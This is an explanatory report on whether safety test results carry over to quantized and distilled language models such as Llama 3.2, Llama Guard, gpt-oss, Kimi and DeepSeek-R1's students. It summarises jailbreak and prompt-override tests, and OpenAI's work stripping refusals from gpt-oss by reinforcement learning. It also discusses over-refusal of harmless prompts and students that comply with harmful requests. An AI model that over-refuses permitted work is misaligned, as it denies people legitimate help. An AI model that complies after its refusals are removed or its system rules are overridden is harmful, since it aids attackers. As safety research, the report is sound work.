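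Meta at least tells readers that it tested larger models for these risks, but this information can get lost when others reprint the card. The paragraph on cyberattacks in NVIDIA's version for its customers describes the same studies but doesn't mention the 405B model or Meta's reasoning about smaller ones. A reader could easily conclude that Meta ran the studies on Llama 3.2.

The claims about the quantized models spread in a similar way. The newsletter item *Meta shrinks Llama models for faster on-device AI* described the new versions as smaller and faster "while maintaining high quality and safety", but did not mention that Meta had published no figure for safety.

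Meta may still have tested the quantized models for safety. When it said it "evaluated" them, it may well have been referring to such tests, and it already had adversarial prompts from its work on the original models. It had also run the quantized models on twelve benchmarks in its English table and seven translations of MMLU, so running another set of prompts would have added little work.

Outsiders could run the tests themselves, but the file format made this harder. Meta built the models for ExecuTorch, software for running models on phones, while many test programs expect the standard Hugging Face format. Five days after the release, a user asked for that format on the 3B QLoRA model's page (rootw0rm (2024), in *excited to try this, HF format when?*), and asked again in December. The format may be one reason why researchers who measured the loss of refusals in 4-bit Llama 3.2 models used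 third-party AWQ and GPTQ builds, whose weights differ from those in Meta's official builds.

App developers still use the official versions. Software Mansion's *LLAMA3_2_3B_QLORA*, a documentation page for a mobile app library, now directs developers from the QLoRA version of the 3B model to the SpinQuant version. The QLoRA version had further training on Meta's chat data, while Meta calibrated the SpinQuant version on Wikipedia, and developers have no safety figure for either.

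### How Meta compressed its content filter

Llama Guard is a family of language models that developers can use as filters on a user's request, a chat model's answer, or both. The filter labels the text "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, names the type of harm from a list of 13, such as violent crime or hate. In the Llama 3.2 card, Meta recommends the 1B filter or its "mobile-optimized version" for phones. Meta released the mobile version, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, in September 2024.

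Meta changed much more than the precision of the weights. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*, the filter's model card, describes these steps:

- **Pruning.** Meta ran about 1,000 batches of text through the filter to see which layers and which units inside the layers contributed least. It removed these, which left 12 layers and about 1,123 million weights.
- **Distillation.** It then trained the pruned filter to match the output probabilities of Llama Guard 3-8B, a much larger filter.
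- **A smaller output layer.** A language model normally calculates a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens. The filter needs only 20 of them, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the digits for the harm categories. By dropping the rest, Meta cut the output layer from 262.6 million weights to 40,960.
- **Quantization-aware training.** Meta trained the filter with simulated 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. Each scale factor covers 256 weights, compared with 32 in the chat models, which saves memory but makes the rounding coarser.

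About 860 million weights remain after the output layer shrinks. At half a byte each they take 430 MB, and 16-bit scale factors bring the total to about 437 MB. This is close to the 440 MB that Fedorov, Delpierre Coudert and colleagues (2024) report in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, which is about a seventh of the size of the uncompressed 1B filter. They also report that the compressed filter runs on an ordinary Android phone at 30 tokens per second or more, and that its safety scores are "comparable or superior" to those of the larger one.

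### The filter's results by language

Meta could hardly have released the compressed filter without measuring its safety performance, because any test of whether compression damaged the filter measures how well it catches harmful text and lets harmless text through. A chat model, by contrast, can keep its quality scores while refusing fewer harmful requests.

The card gives two measures. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags. The F1 score combines two kinds of error:

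F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful items that the filter catches, FP the number of harmless items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. A perfect filter scores 1. Meta used its own test set for the languages, plus XSTest, a public set of prompts that tests whether a system wrongly rejects harmless requests that look dangerous:

| Test | F1, original 1B filter | F1, compressed | False positives, original 1B filter | False positives, compressed |
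|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.845 | 0.835 | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.837 | 0.852 | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.763 | 0.830 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 0.680 | 0.564 | 5.7% | 11.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.723 | 0.792 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |
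| Thai | 0.749 | 0.831 | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| XSTest | 0.821 | 0.737 | 6.8% | 15.2% |

Across the ten languages, the average F1 score is 0.821 both before and after compression, and the English results also show no harm. But the false-positive rate rose in seven of the ten languages, and its average went from 7.9% to about 11.5%. The rate quadrupled in German and more than doubled on XSTest. "Comparable or superior" is a fair description of the average F1 score but not of the false positives. The Italian figures are identical to three decimal places before and after compression, which would be quite a coincidence after so many changes to the model and may be a copying error.

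The card doesn't state what share of harmful items the filter catches (its recall), but the two measures allow an estimate. If the test set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless items,

recall = F1 · (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1),

where FPR is the false-positive rate. By this estimate, recall in German rose from 76% to 82%, so the compressed filter flags more of everything, harmful or not. In Hindi it fell from 54% to 44%. There the compressed filter misses more harmful text and also blocks more harmless text. The estimate for Hindi changes with the mix of items, but recall fell unless harmless items outnumbered harmful ones by about eight to one.

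The table doesn't isolate the effect of quantization, because Meta compares the original 1B filter with one it had pruned, distilled and quantized. Distillation from the larger filter may explain some of the gains, such as those in Portuguese and Thai, and pruning may explain some of the losses. This doesn't matter to a developer choosing between the two filters, since the figures are for the files available.

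The page for *Llama-Guard-3-1B-GGUF-INT8 (Optimized for Android)*, an unofficial 8-bit build of the filter, cites the German false-positive rate of about 14.5% as a reason to avoid Meta's 4-bit version. The build's developer blames heavy quantization for the increase, although the pruning may have contributed.

The filter's test results cannot replace results for the chat model it protects. Suppose a chat model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the filter catches 82% of the harmful answers that remain. Then 0.9% of harmful requests still lead to a harmful answer (5% × 18%). If the quantized chat model refuses only 90%, the figure doubles to 1.8% with the same filter. For a phone running both of Meta's compressed models, a developer can look up an estimate of the filter's catch rate but not of the chat model's refusal rate.

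### Later releases

Meta has continued to offer models at low precision. Llama 4, from 2025, came with 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (int4) options, and in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, another model with downloadable weights. Based on the Llama 3.2 card, it seems useful to check whether the documentation for such models reports separate safety results, as well as benchmark scores, for the low-precision version.

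Meta's next filter was also a compressed model with published safety results. According to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout, removing its routed experts, each of which processes only some tokens. Scout is a chat model, so the filter has no uncompressed version to compare it with, and Meta compared it with Llama Guard 3-8B instead. In the results that NVIDIA reproduces, the new filter caught 69% of harmful answers in English, 4 points more than the old one, and flagged 11% of harmless ones, 3 points fewer. In other languages, it caught only 43% of harmful answers, 2 points fewer than the old one, and flagged 3% of harmless ones.

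## OpenAI's gpt-oss and other models trained to ship at low precision

Google and Meta compressed models they had already finished, and their documentation doesn't make clear which weights the safety results describe. OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for download in August 2025. It published them only in a 4-bit format and says it ran all its tests in that format. Its safety results therefore apply to the weights that people download, but not to the versions that people make from them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has since released several large 4-bit models. It is equally clear about the precision of its benchmark scores, but its announcement of the first of these models contains no safety results.

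### Training with 4-bit experts

Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains blocks of weights called experts (128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller one), and a small router picks four of them for each token. OpenAI stores the experts in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per weight. It keeps all other weights, including those for the router and attention, at 16 bits.

In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI puts the experts' share of the weights at over 90%. For the larger model it is 98%:

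| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Weights in the expert layers | 114.7 billion (98%) | 19.1 billion (91%) |
| Size if every weight had 16 bits | 234 GB | 42 GB |
| Published size | 65 GB | 14 GB |

In the larger model, the experts take about 61 GB at 4.25 bits per weight and the remaining 2.1 billion weights take about 4 GB at 16 bits, which together account for the published size. The model fits on a single 80 GB graphics card, while a 16-bit version would need at least three such cards.

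The timing of the rounding matters for safety because OpenAI applied it during post-training, the same stage in which it taught the models to refuse harmful requests. It taught them using deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. If the rounding was active throughout that stage, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the models learned their refusals with the rounded weights. Gemma 3, by contrast, learned to refuse at 16 bits, and Google then had to train the 4-bit copy to behave the same way.

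### The precision of OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's clearest statement about testing is on the download page for the larger model, *gpt-oss-120b*: "All evals were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization." The model card doesn't include this statement. Its section on quantization, like the one in the web version, covers the format and file sizes but doesn't mention the tests.

A mirror of the page's history shows that OpenAI first described the expert layers as trained with "native MXFP4 precision". It later changed this to post-training with MXFP4 and added the sentence about tests. The correction is useful because "native" could suggest that OpenAI had trained the models at 4 bits from the beginning. The new wording describes something closer to quantization-aware training, done as part of the main post-training instead of afterwards.

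The size of the download supports the claim that no higher-precision version is available. In autumn 2025, the files in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository totaled 196 GB, which fits the three copies of about 65 GB each that OpenAI provides for different programs. A single 16-bit copy would need 234 GB, more than the whole repository.

OpenAI may still have a higher-precision version of gpt-oss internally, since developers usually keep one during quantization-aware training. Training adjusts that version so that the model gives good answers with rounded weights. Nobody has to check how well it works without rounding, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the real model.

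Some software also runs the published weights at 16 bits. OpenAI's simplest example program does so, according to *gpt-oss-120*, OpenAI's guide to the code. This takes more memory but doesn't undo the quantization. A 16-bit number can represent every MXFP4 value exactly, so the program calculates with the same rounded weights.

Without a 16-bit version to compare against, outsiders cannot measure how rounding changed the models' behaviour. Tests of other models in MXFP4 are a poor substitute. Kaya, for example, converted three small chat models that had been trained at higher precision, so their training had not adapted them to the format.

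### Safety results for a 4-bit model

Most of the safety figures in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* are shares of answers that did not break OpenAI's content policies, as judged by another language model. They are not quite refusal rates, since a harmless partial answer also counts as a success. OpenAI tested both models on three kinds of prompt:

- **Disallowed content.** These are direct requests for such things as hate speech or criminal advice. OpenAI has a standard set, which its recent models nearly all pass, and a harder set with longer conversations that resemble real use.
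- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI inserted known jailbreak techniques into harmful requests.
- **Instruction hierarchy.** The models should obey the system message, which sets the rules for a conversation, over the developer's message, and the developer's message over the user's. In these tests a user tries to get around a rule, for instance by tricking the model into writing "access granted".

The table compares the results with those for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is available only as a hosted service. The ranges cover OpenAI's separate categories, and the average is a simple one across the 11 categories of the harder set:

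| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, standard set | 96.7–100% | 94.7–100% | 95.5–100% |
| Disallowed content, harder set (average) | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Harder set: non-violent illicit requests | 69.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| Harder set: violent illicit requests | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 97.9–99.3% | 96.0–98.2% | 97.4–99.1% |
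| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resisting a user's attempt to override the system message | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Not writing a phrase that the developer has banned | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |

The two 4-bit models are about as safe as o4-mini on harmful requests and jailbreaks. A developer can therefore ship a 4-bit model with good safety scores, at least when it trains the model for that precision. Both models did worst on non-violent illicit requests, where roughly a third of their answers broke OpenAI's policies, but o4-mini did no better.

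The gpt-oss models, especially the smaller one, are clearly worse than o4-mini at following the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI points out that a company that tries to block a jailbreak by adding a rule to the system message may therefore get less protection from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. OpenAI writes that it doesn't know why the models do worse. The rounding could have contributed, but the models also differ from o4-mini in size and training, and there is no 16-bit version that would let researchers isolate the effect of rounding.

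OpenAI reports no test of whether the models also refuse harmless requests.

### Tests of deliberately harmful versions

Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it. OpenAI therefore made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b itself, to find out how dangerous the model could become. The main account is by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and they used OpenAI's own training software. The work had two parts:

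1. They removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on ordinary benchmarks.
2. They trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version practised searching the web and learned from expert data. The hacking version practised on 264 security puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden text.

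They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, a stronger hosted model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it significantly helps novices create a known biological threat.

The biology version scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. It did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the harmful versions did about as well as o3 on average. They scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, an openly available model, when both could search the web. The additional training barely improved hacking ability, and no version completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that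 even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area.

The results of these tests are a reasonable upper limit on the danger from later 4-bit copies, to the extent that the training brought out the model's full abilities. Someone who wants harmful answers can remove the refusals entirely, so a loss of refusals through rounding adds little to the risk from determined attackers. Rounding is also unlikely to make a model more capable. The results don't show whether a copy still refuses by default, which is what an ordinary user wants to know.

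Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI based the model card's numbers on the release version, so a footnote in the paper warns that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable. Wallace and colleagues expect the two versions to have similar capabilities, and a small difference would hardly change a conclusion about "High" capability. The card is the better source for refusal rates, where a few percentage points matter. OpenAI's sentence about MXFP4 covers "all evals", so it presumably applies to the retrained versions too, but neither the card nor the paper gives their precision when describing the retraining.

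### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its retraining method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities of AI models. METR calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider only recommendations for better ways to bring out dangerous capabilities or for additional tests of them. The recommendations also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 working days.

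METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results in the draft were for a retrained o4-mini, not for gpt-oss. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. In response to one, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table lists eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would rate a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

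METR does not mention numerical precision in its account. It did not assess gpt-oss as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it, and its review was not meant to cover tests of refusals in everyday use. Its approval is therefore evidence that OpenAI tried hard to make the model dangerous, but it does not independently confirm that OpenAI tested the 4-bit weights. The review was also not fully independent, since METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR removed one reference to the earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but writes that its conclusions stayed the same.

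### Fine-tuned copies of gpt-oss

OpenAI encourages developers to adapt gpt-oss to their own purposes, and this reopens the gap between the tested weights and the ones in use. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* explains that training directly in MXFP4 has not yet proved stable. NVIDIA recommends a detour through 16 bits:

1. Convert the MXFP4 weights to 16 bits, which leaves their values unchanged.
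2. Fine-tune the 16-bit model on examples of the desired behaviour.
3. Continue training at a low learning rate with simulated 4-bit rounding.
4. Save the result in MXFP4 again.

The third step helps because plain rounding erases some of the changes made in fine-tuning and exaggerates others. MXFP4 has no level between 3 and 4, measured in units of the block's scale factor. Suppose a weight starts at 3. If fine-tuning raises it to 3.3, rounding returns it to 3 and the change is lost. If fine-tuning raises it to 3.6, rounding turns it into 4, so the change grows from 0.6 to 1. Training with simulated rounding can correct for this, but only for the kinds of prompt in the training data.

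One of NVIDIA's two examples concerns refusals and uses FalseReject, an Amazon dataset of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. Before NVIDIA's training, gpt-oss-20b passed only 30% of these prompts, and afterward it passed 98%. The low initial score suggests that part of the original model's good record on harmful requests comes from excessive caution.

A model that answered every request, however harmful, would score 100% on this test. NVIDIA lists safety among the things its method improves, but it reports no test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The model may have learned to tell harmless from harmful requests more accurately, or it may simply refuse less. To find out, a developer would have to run harmful prompts like OpenAI's on the original model, the 16-bit fine-tuned model and the final MXFP4 version. Comparing the last two would also show whether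 the new rounding had any effect of its own.

OpenAI doesn't claim to cover adapted models, and its model card describes their safety as a decision for those who build with them. Unadapted copies can also differ from the tested model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) mentions that Microsoft is bringing GPU-optimized versions of the smaller model to Windows, but not whether these keep the original MXFP4 weights. Users of these versions need to know this before they can rely on OpenAI's figures.

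### Moonshot AI's 4-bit models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, in November 2025. Like gpt-oss, it is a mixture of experts that its developer trained for 4-bit expert weights during post-training. The format is INT4, whose levels are evenly spaced whole numbers. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, the model takes about 594 GB, while the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct took just over 1 TB with 8-bit weights.

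Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains why the company did not simply round the finished model's weights. Quantization often makes reasoning models much worse, probably because they write very long texts before they answer, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Moonshot reports that training the model for INT4 avoided this problem and roughly doubled its generation speed.

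Moonshot states that all its benchmark results are for INT4 precision, and its notes give the settings, token limits and number of runs for many of them. It also warns that the chat mode on its website may not reproduce the scores, because the model has fewer tools there. But the benchmarks cover reasoning, programming and web search, and the announcement has no figures for harmful requests or jailbreaks. Moonshot may have run such tests without mentioning them. By contrast, Google described safety tests for Gemma 3, which has a 4-bit version, but didn't say at what precision it ran them.

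Moonshot has continued to use 4-bit weights. The official Kimi K2.6 has them, according to *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, the page for an unofficial conversion. Moonshot switched to the MXFP4 format for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. NVIDIA reports that Moonshot simulated the rounding from the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, onward, and that the model rounds its intermediate results to 8 bits.

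At least one outsider has tested the official K3 weights for safety. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined areas including refusals, jailbreaks, honesty and dangerous knowledge in two set-ups. The first was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a content filter on. The second was another company's service, which ran the official MXFP4 weights without reasoning or that filter. The audit can show how K3 behaves in each set-up, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of quantization, because the reasoning and filter settings also differed. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the comparison models, reportedly also had 4-bit precision built into its training.

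| Model | Released weights | Examples of tests at that precision |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Experts in MXFP4 | OpenAI's capability and safety tests |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Experts in INT4 | Moonshot's capability benchmarks; no safety results in its announcement |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4-bit | An outside score for general knowledge |
| Kimi K3 | MXFP4 | Agarwal's safety audit, in one of two set-ups |

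Other people then quantize these 4-bit models again, usually because their hardware runs another format faster. The developer of the K2.6 conversion changed the official weights to MXFP4 with plain rounding and also rounded the intermediate results to 4 bits. The score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* converts K3 in the opposite direction, from MXFP4 to INT4. It uses one scale factor for every 128 weights instead of every 32, which makes the rounding coarser. Four benchmark scores stayed within two standard errors of the published ones, so any loss was too small for those tests to detect.

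NVIDIA did the same on a commercial scale in August 2026, when it published *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), a conversion to its own 4-bit format for companies that host the model. Both K3 conversions are still 4-bit, but their stored weights differ from Moonshot's, so Agarwal's results for the official MXFP4 weights may not apply to them.

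## Distilled models: DeepSeek-R1's small versions and the smaller siblings of closed models

Converting Kimi K3 from one 4-bit format to another changes its stored weights, but the result is still a copy of K3. A distilled model differs much more from the model that taught it, because it usually starts as a different model. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six distilled models built on Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek has published reasoning scores for all six, but its later safety report covers R1 and none of them. Outside researchers have tested the distilled models for safety, and the results differ by language and type of request.

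### How DeepSeek made the students

R1 has 671 billion weights, while the students have between 1.5 and 70 billion. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it trained them:

1. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check.
2. It let this early version solve a large number of problems and kept only correct, readable solutions, about 600,000 in total.
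3. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, factual questions and translation. Many came from the training data of V3, its earlier chat model.
4. It fine-tuned the six smaller models on all 800,000 samples and released them without any reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning of this kind minimises

L = −Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t of the sample answer, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token. Unlike Google's 4-bit Gemma 3, DeepSeek's students learned only from finished text, not from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher was almost equally likely to refuse a request or to answer it, the student saw whichever reply ended up in the data and learned nothing about how close the decision was.

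After collecting the samples, DeepSeek put R1 through a second round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. It judged harmlessness with a separate model that it had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The students skipped this stage, and their reasoning samples came from a version of R1 that had not been through it either. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek describes the 800,000 samples as "generated with DeepSeek-R1", without distinguishing that earlier version from the final R1.

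About 75% of the samples are mathematics or programming. DeepSeek reused V3's data for the 178,000 general samples, so some of them may contain refusals, but it doesn't list safety as a category.

### Two predecessors for each student

A quantized model has one original, whose safety results might carry over, while a distilled model has two predecessors, the teacher and the model that the developer fine-tuned. R1's safety results may not apply to its distilled versions, because they have different weights and did not go through R1's harmlessness training. The starting models' results may not apply either, because fine-tuning changed their weights to make them behave differently.

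The six students also started from different kinds of models. The largest began as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning could weaken those refusals. The other five began as pre-trained models with little or no training as assistants, so they had few refusals to weaken. Any caution they show probably comes from the 800,000 samples or from pre-training text.

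DeepSeek warns in its ethics statement that anyone can fine-tune a public model and that this "could compromise inherent safety protections". The warning is about R1, but DeepSeek's own fine-tuning of Llama 3.3 carried the same risk.

### What DeepSeek reported about safety

In its R1 model card, DeepSeek reports reasoning scores for the distilled models and explains how to run them, writing that they "can be utilized in the same manner as Qwen or Llama models". The sentence is about software, but a developer who already uses Llama could easily take it to mean that nothing else has changed.

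The extended version of *DeepSeek-R1* names five benchmarks for the students: two in mathematics, two in programming and one in advanced science. It also has a long safety report, which uses public scores recorded in April 2025, three months after the release. The report covers R1 and V3 in five parts:

- **Filter.** DeepSeek's own service checks conversations for suspicious keywords and sends the flagged ones to V3 for review. The system can then retract the answer.
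- **Public benchmarks.** R1 averaged 95.0% on six safety benchmarks with the filter and 85.9% without it.
- **DeepSeek's own test set.** Without the filter, 25.2% of R1's answers to 1,120 questions were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for V3 and 22.0% for GPT-4o.
- **Languages.** DeepSeek tested 9,330 questions in 50 languages and found no language in which R1 did especially badly.
- **Jailbreaks.** When DeepSeek added jailbreak instructions to the questions, the share of unsafe answers without the filter rose to 85.9%. With the filter it was 4.3%.

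None of these results is for a distilled model. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has an ethics statement with much the same wording, which rates R1's safety as moderate, refers readers to a supplement for details, and doesn't mention the distilled models.

DeepSeek may have tested the distilled models and left out the results. It also had a reason to give them less attention, because it presented them as a demonstration that distillation works and left further training to other researchers. But anyone can download the weights, and they don't come with the filter. DeepSeek advises developers who build services on R1 to add a similar one. For the distilled models, the results without a filter would matter most, but DeepSeek's report doesn't include them.

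### Tests of the 70B student in English

Llama 3.3 70B is the best case for measuring what distillation does to refusals, since it was a finished chat model beforehand. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared it with the 70B student and with R1. They also tested o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI offers only as a service. GPT-4o judged the answers. In the first four rows, the figure is the share of safe responses to harmful tasks. In the last row, it is the share of harmless requests that the model answered in full:

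| Test | Number of prompts | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 5,694 | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Code interpreter (running harmful code) | 500 | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Spear phishing (deceiving a chosen victim) | 200 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
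| XSTest (harmless requests answered) | 250 | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 92.8% |

The student was less safe than Llama on all four tests of harmful requests. The 6.9-point drop on AirBench is well outside chance (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 9 points), and the 27-point drop on the code test is very large, but the difference on MITRE is small enough to be chance. The student also refused slightly more harmless requests (a difference of only five prompts), so it didn't become more willing to answer everything.

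The student scored below both Llama and R1 on AirBench and the code test, so it would have been wrong to assume that its scores on those tests fell between theirs. On MITRE, its score did fall between them.

Results also differed by topic in ways the averages don't show. On AirBench, Llama was more than 20 points safer than the student in categories such as security risks, but the student was 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

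Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning examples accidentally weakened Llama's earlier safety training. They also noticed that R1 and its student write out their reasoning first and refuse only if it identifies the request as unsafe, whereas an ordinary chat model usually refuses at once. Most of the training samples are mathematics and code, where safety never comes up, so the student had little training in judging whether a request is unsafe.

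### Tests of all six students in Chinese

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecom company China Unicom tested every distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 on a two-part Chinese benchmark. In the first part, the model identifies risky content in multiple-choice questions. In the second, it should decline risky questions. For the second part, the researchers measured how often the model refused, how often it gave a responsible answer with some positive guidance, and how often its answer was harmful.

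On average, the distilled models did slightly worse than the comparison group on three of the four measures. Multiple-choice accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 76.2% for the comparison group, refusals were 59.4% compared with 60.7%, and responsible answers were 50.7% compared with 55.6%. But the distilled models also gave fewer harmful answers, 3.1% compared with 5.6%. Refusals and harmful answers can both be lower because many answers are neither.

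Zhang and colleagues describe the results as a comparison before and after distillation. This is correct for only one of the six pairs. They compared each student with an instruction-tuned ("Instruct") model, while DeepSeek had started five of the students from pre-trained models:

| Student | DeepSeek's starting model | Refusals: Instruct model → student | Harmful answers: Instruct model → student |
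|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Pre-trained | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | Pre-trained | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | Pre-trained | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Pre-trained | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | Pre-trained | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | Instruct | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

For the 70B model, where the comparison is valid, distillation seems to have made the answers safer. The percentages fit a set of 463 questions, so harmful answers fell from 32 to 16. The rise in refusals is small enough to be due to chance. The same distilled model became less safe in the English tests by Zhou and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text before, and DeepSeek's samples contain a lot of it, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement. The 70B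 model also got worse in one area of the Chinese test, where its refusals of discriminatory questions fell from 25.9% to 19.8%.

The other five rows can't show what distillation did, but they can help a developer choose between Qwen's own chat model and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. At 14B and 32B, Qwen's model gave no harmful answers, while the distilled model gave about six and four, respectively, out of 463. At 1.5B, the distilled model was clearly safer, and this pair accounts for more than half of the average fall in harmful answers.

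The five students that started from pre-trained models refused about as often as chat models of the same size, even though DeepSeek gave them no separate safety training. This suggests that they learned to refuse some requests from the samples or from the text used in pre-training.

### Adding safety training to the students

Developers can repair some of the damage with further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled models on about 50,000 samples, mixing safety examples with reasoning examples to preserve reasoning ability. The average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful answers fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Losses in reasoning were small, at most 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.1 in programming across all the models, including R1, and some science scores improved.

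They checked for side effects on reasoning but not for refusals of harmless requests, which can be a serious problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examined two versions of the 7B Qwen student that other researchers had trained to be safer. The original student refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, while the safer versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. A developer who reported only the refusal rate for harmful requests could make either version look successful.

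Distilling a safe teacher's answers doesn't reliably produce a safe student either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three small chat models on a teacher's responses to make them resist jailbreaks, but jailbreaks then succeeded more often. When they trained only on simple refusals, the success rate fell by 1.71% for Qwen3 8B and by 6.67% for Llama 3 8B, but it still rose by 6.98% for Gemma 2 2B. They concluded that better training data can reduce the loss of safety. All the models also got worse at school mathematics.

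*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that student models distilled from reasoning models are often inconsistent. The researchers collected eight answers from the student model for each harmful request. Many requests that got an unsafe answer on the first attempt got safe answers more than half the time. The researchers attribute the unsafe behaviour to the base model, which would mean that its tendencies remain after fine-tuning and sometimes reappear.

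Because of this inconsistency, testers should collect several answers to each request and report how many requests produced at least one harmful answer. Suppose a student answers a request safely 60% of the time. A test that collects only one answer has a 60% chance of recording a safe one, but a user who asks eight times has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.6⁸) of getting at least one unsafe answer.

### Small versions of closed models

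OpenAI's mini models, Google's Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku are cheaper models that these companies sell alongside larger ones. Customers use them over the internet and cannot download the weights. DeepSeek disclosed the teacher, the starting models and the size of the training set for its distilled models, but only the developer of a closed model knows these details.

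A small closed model is not necessarily distilled from the larger model with a similar name, though people often presume it is. The presumption is plausible because distillation works well. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%. But a developer can also train a small model from scratch or prune a larger one, as Meta did for Llama Guard. The difference matters less for a safety assessment than it may seem, because the small model has its own weights either way and needs its own behavioural results.

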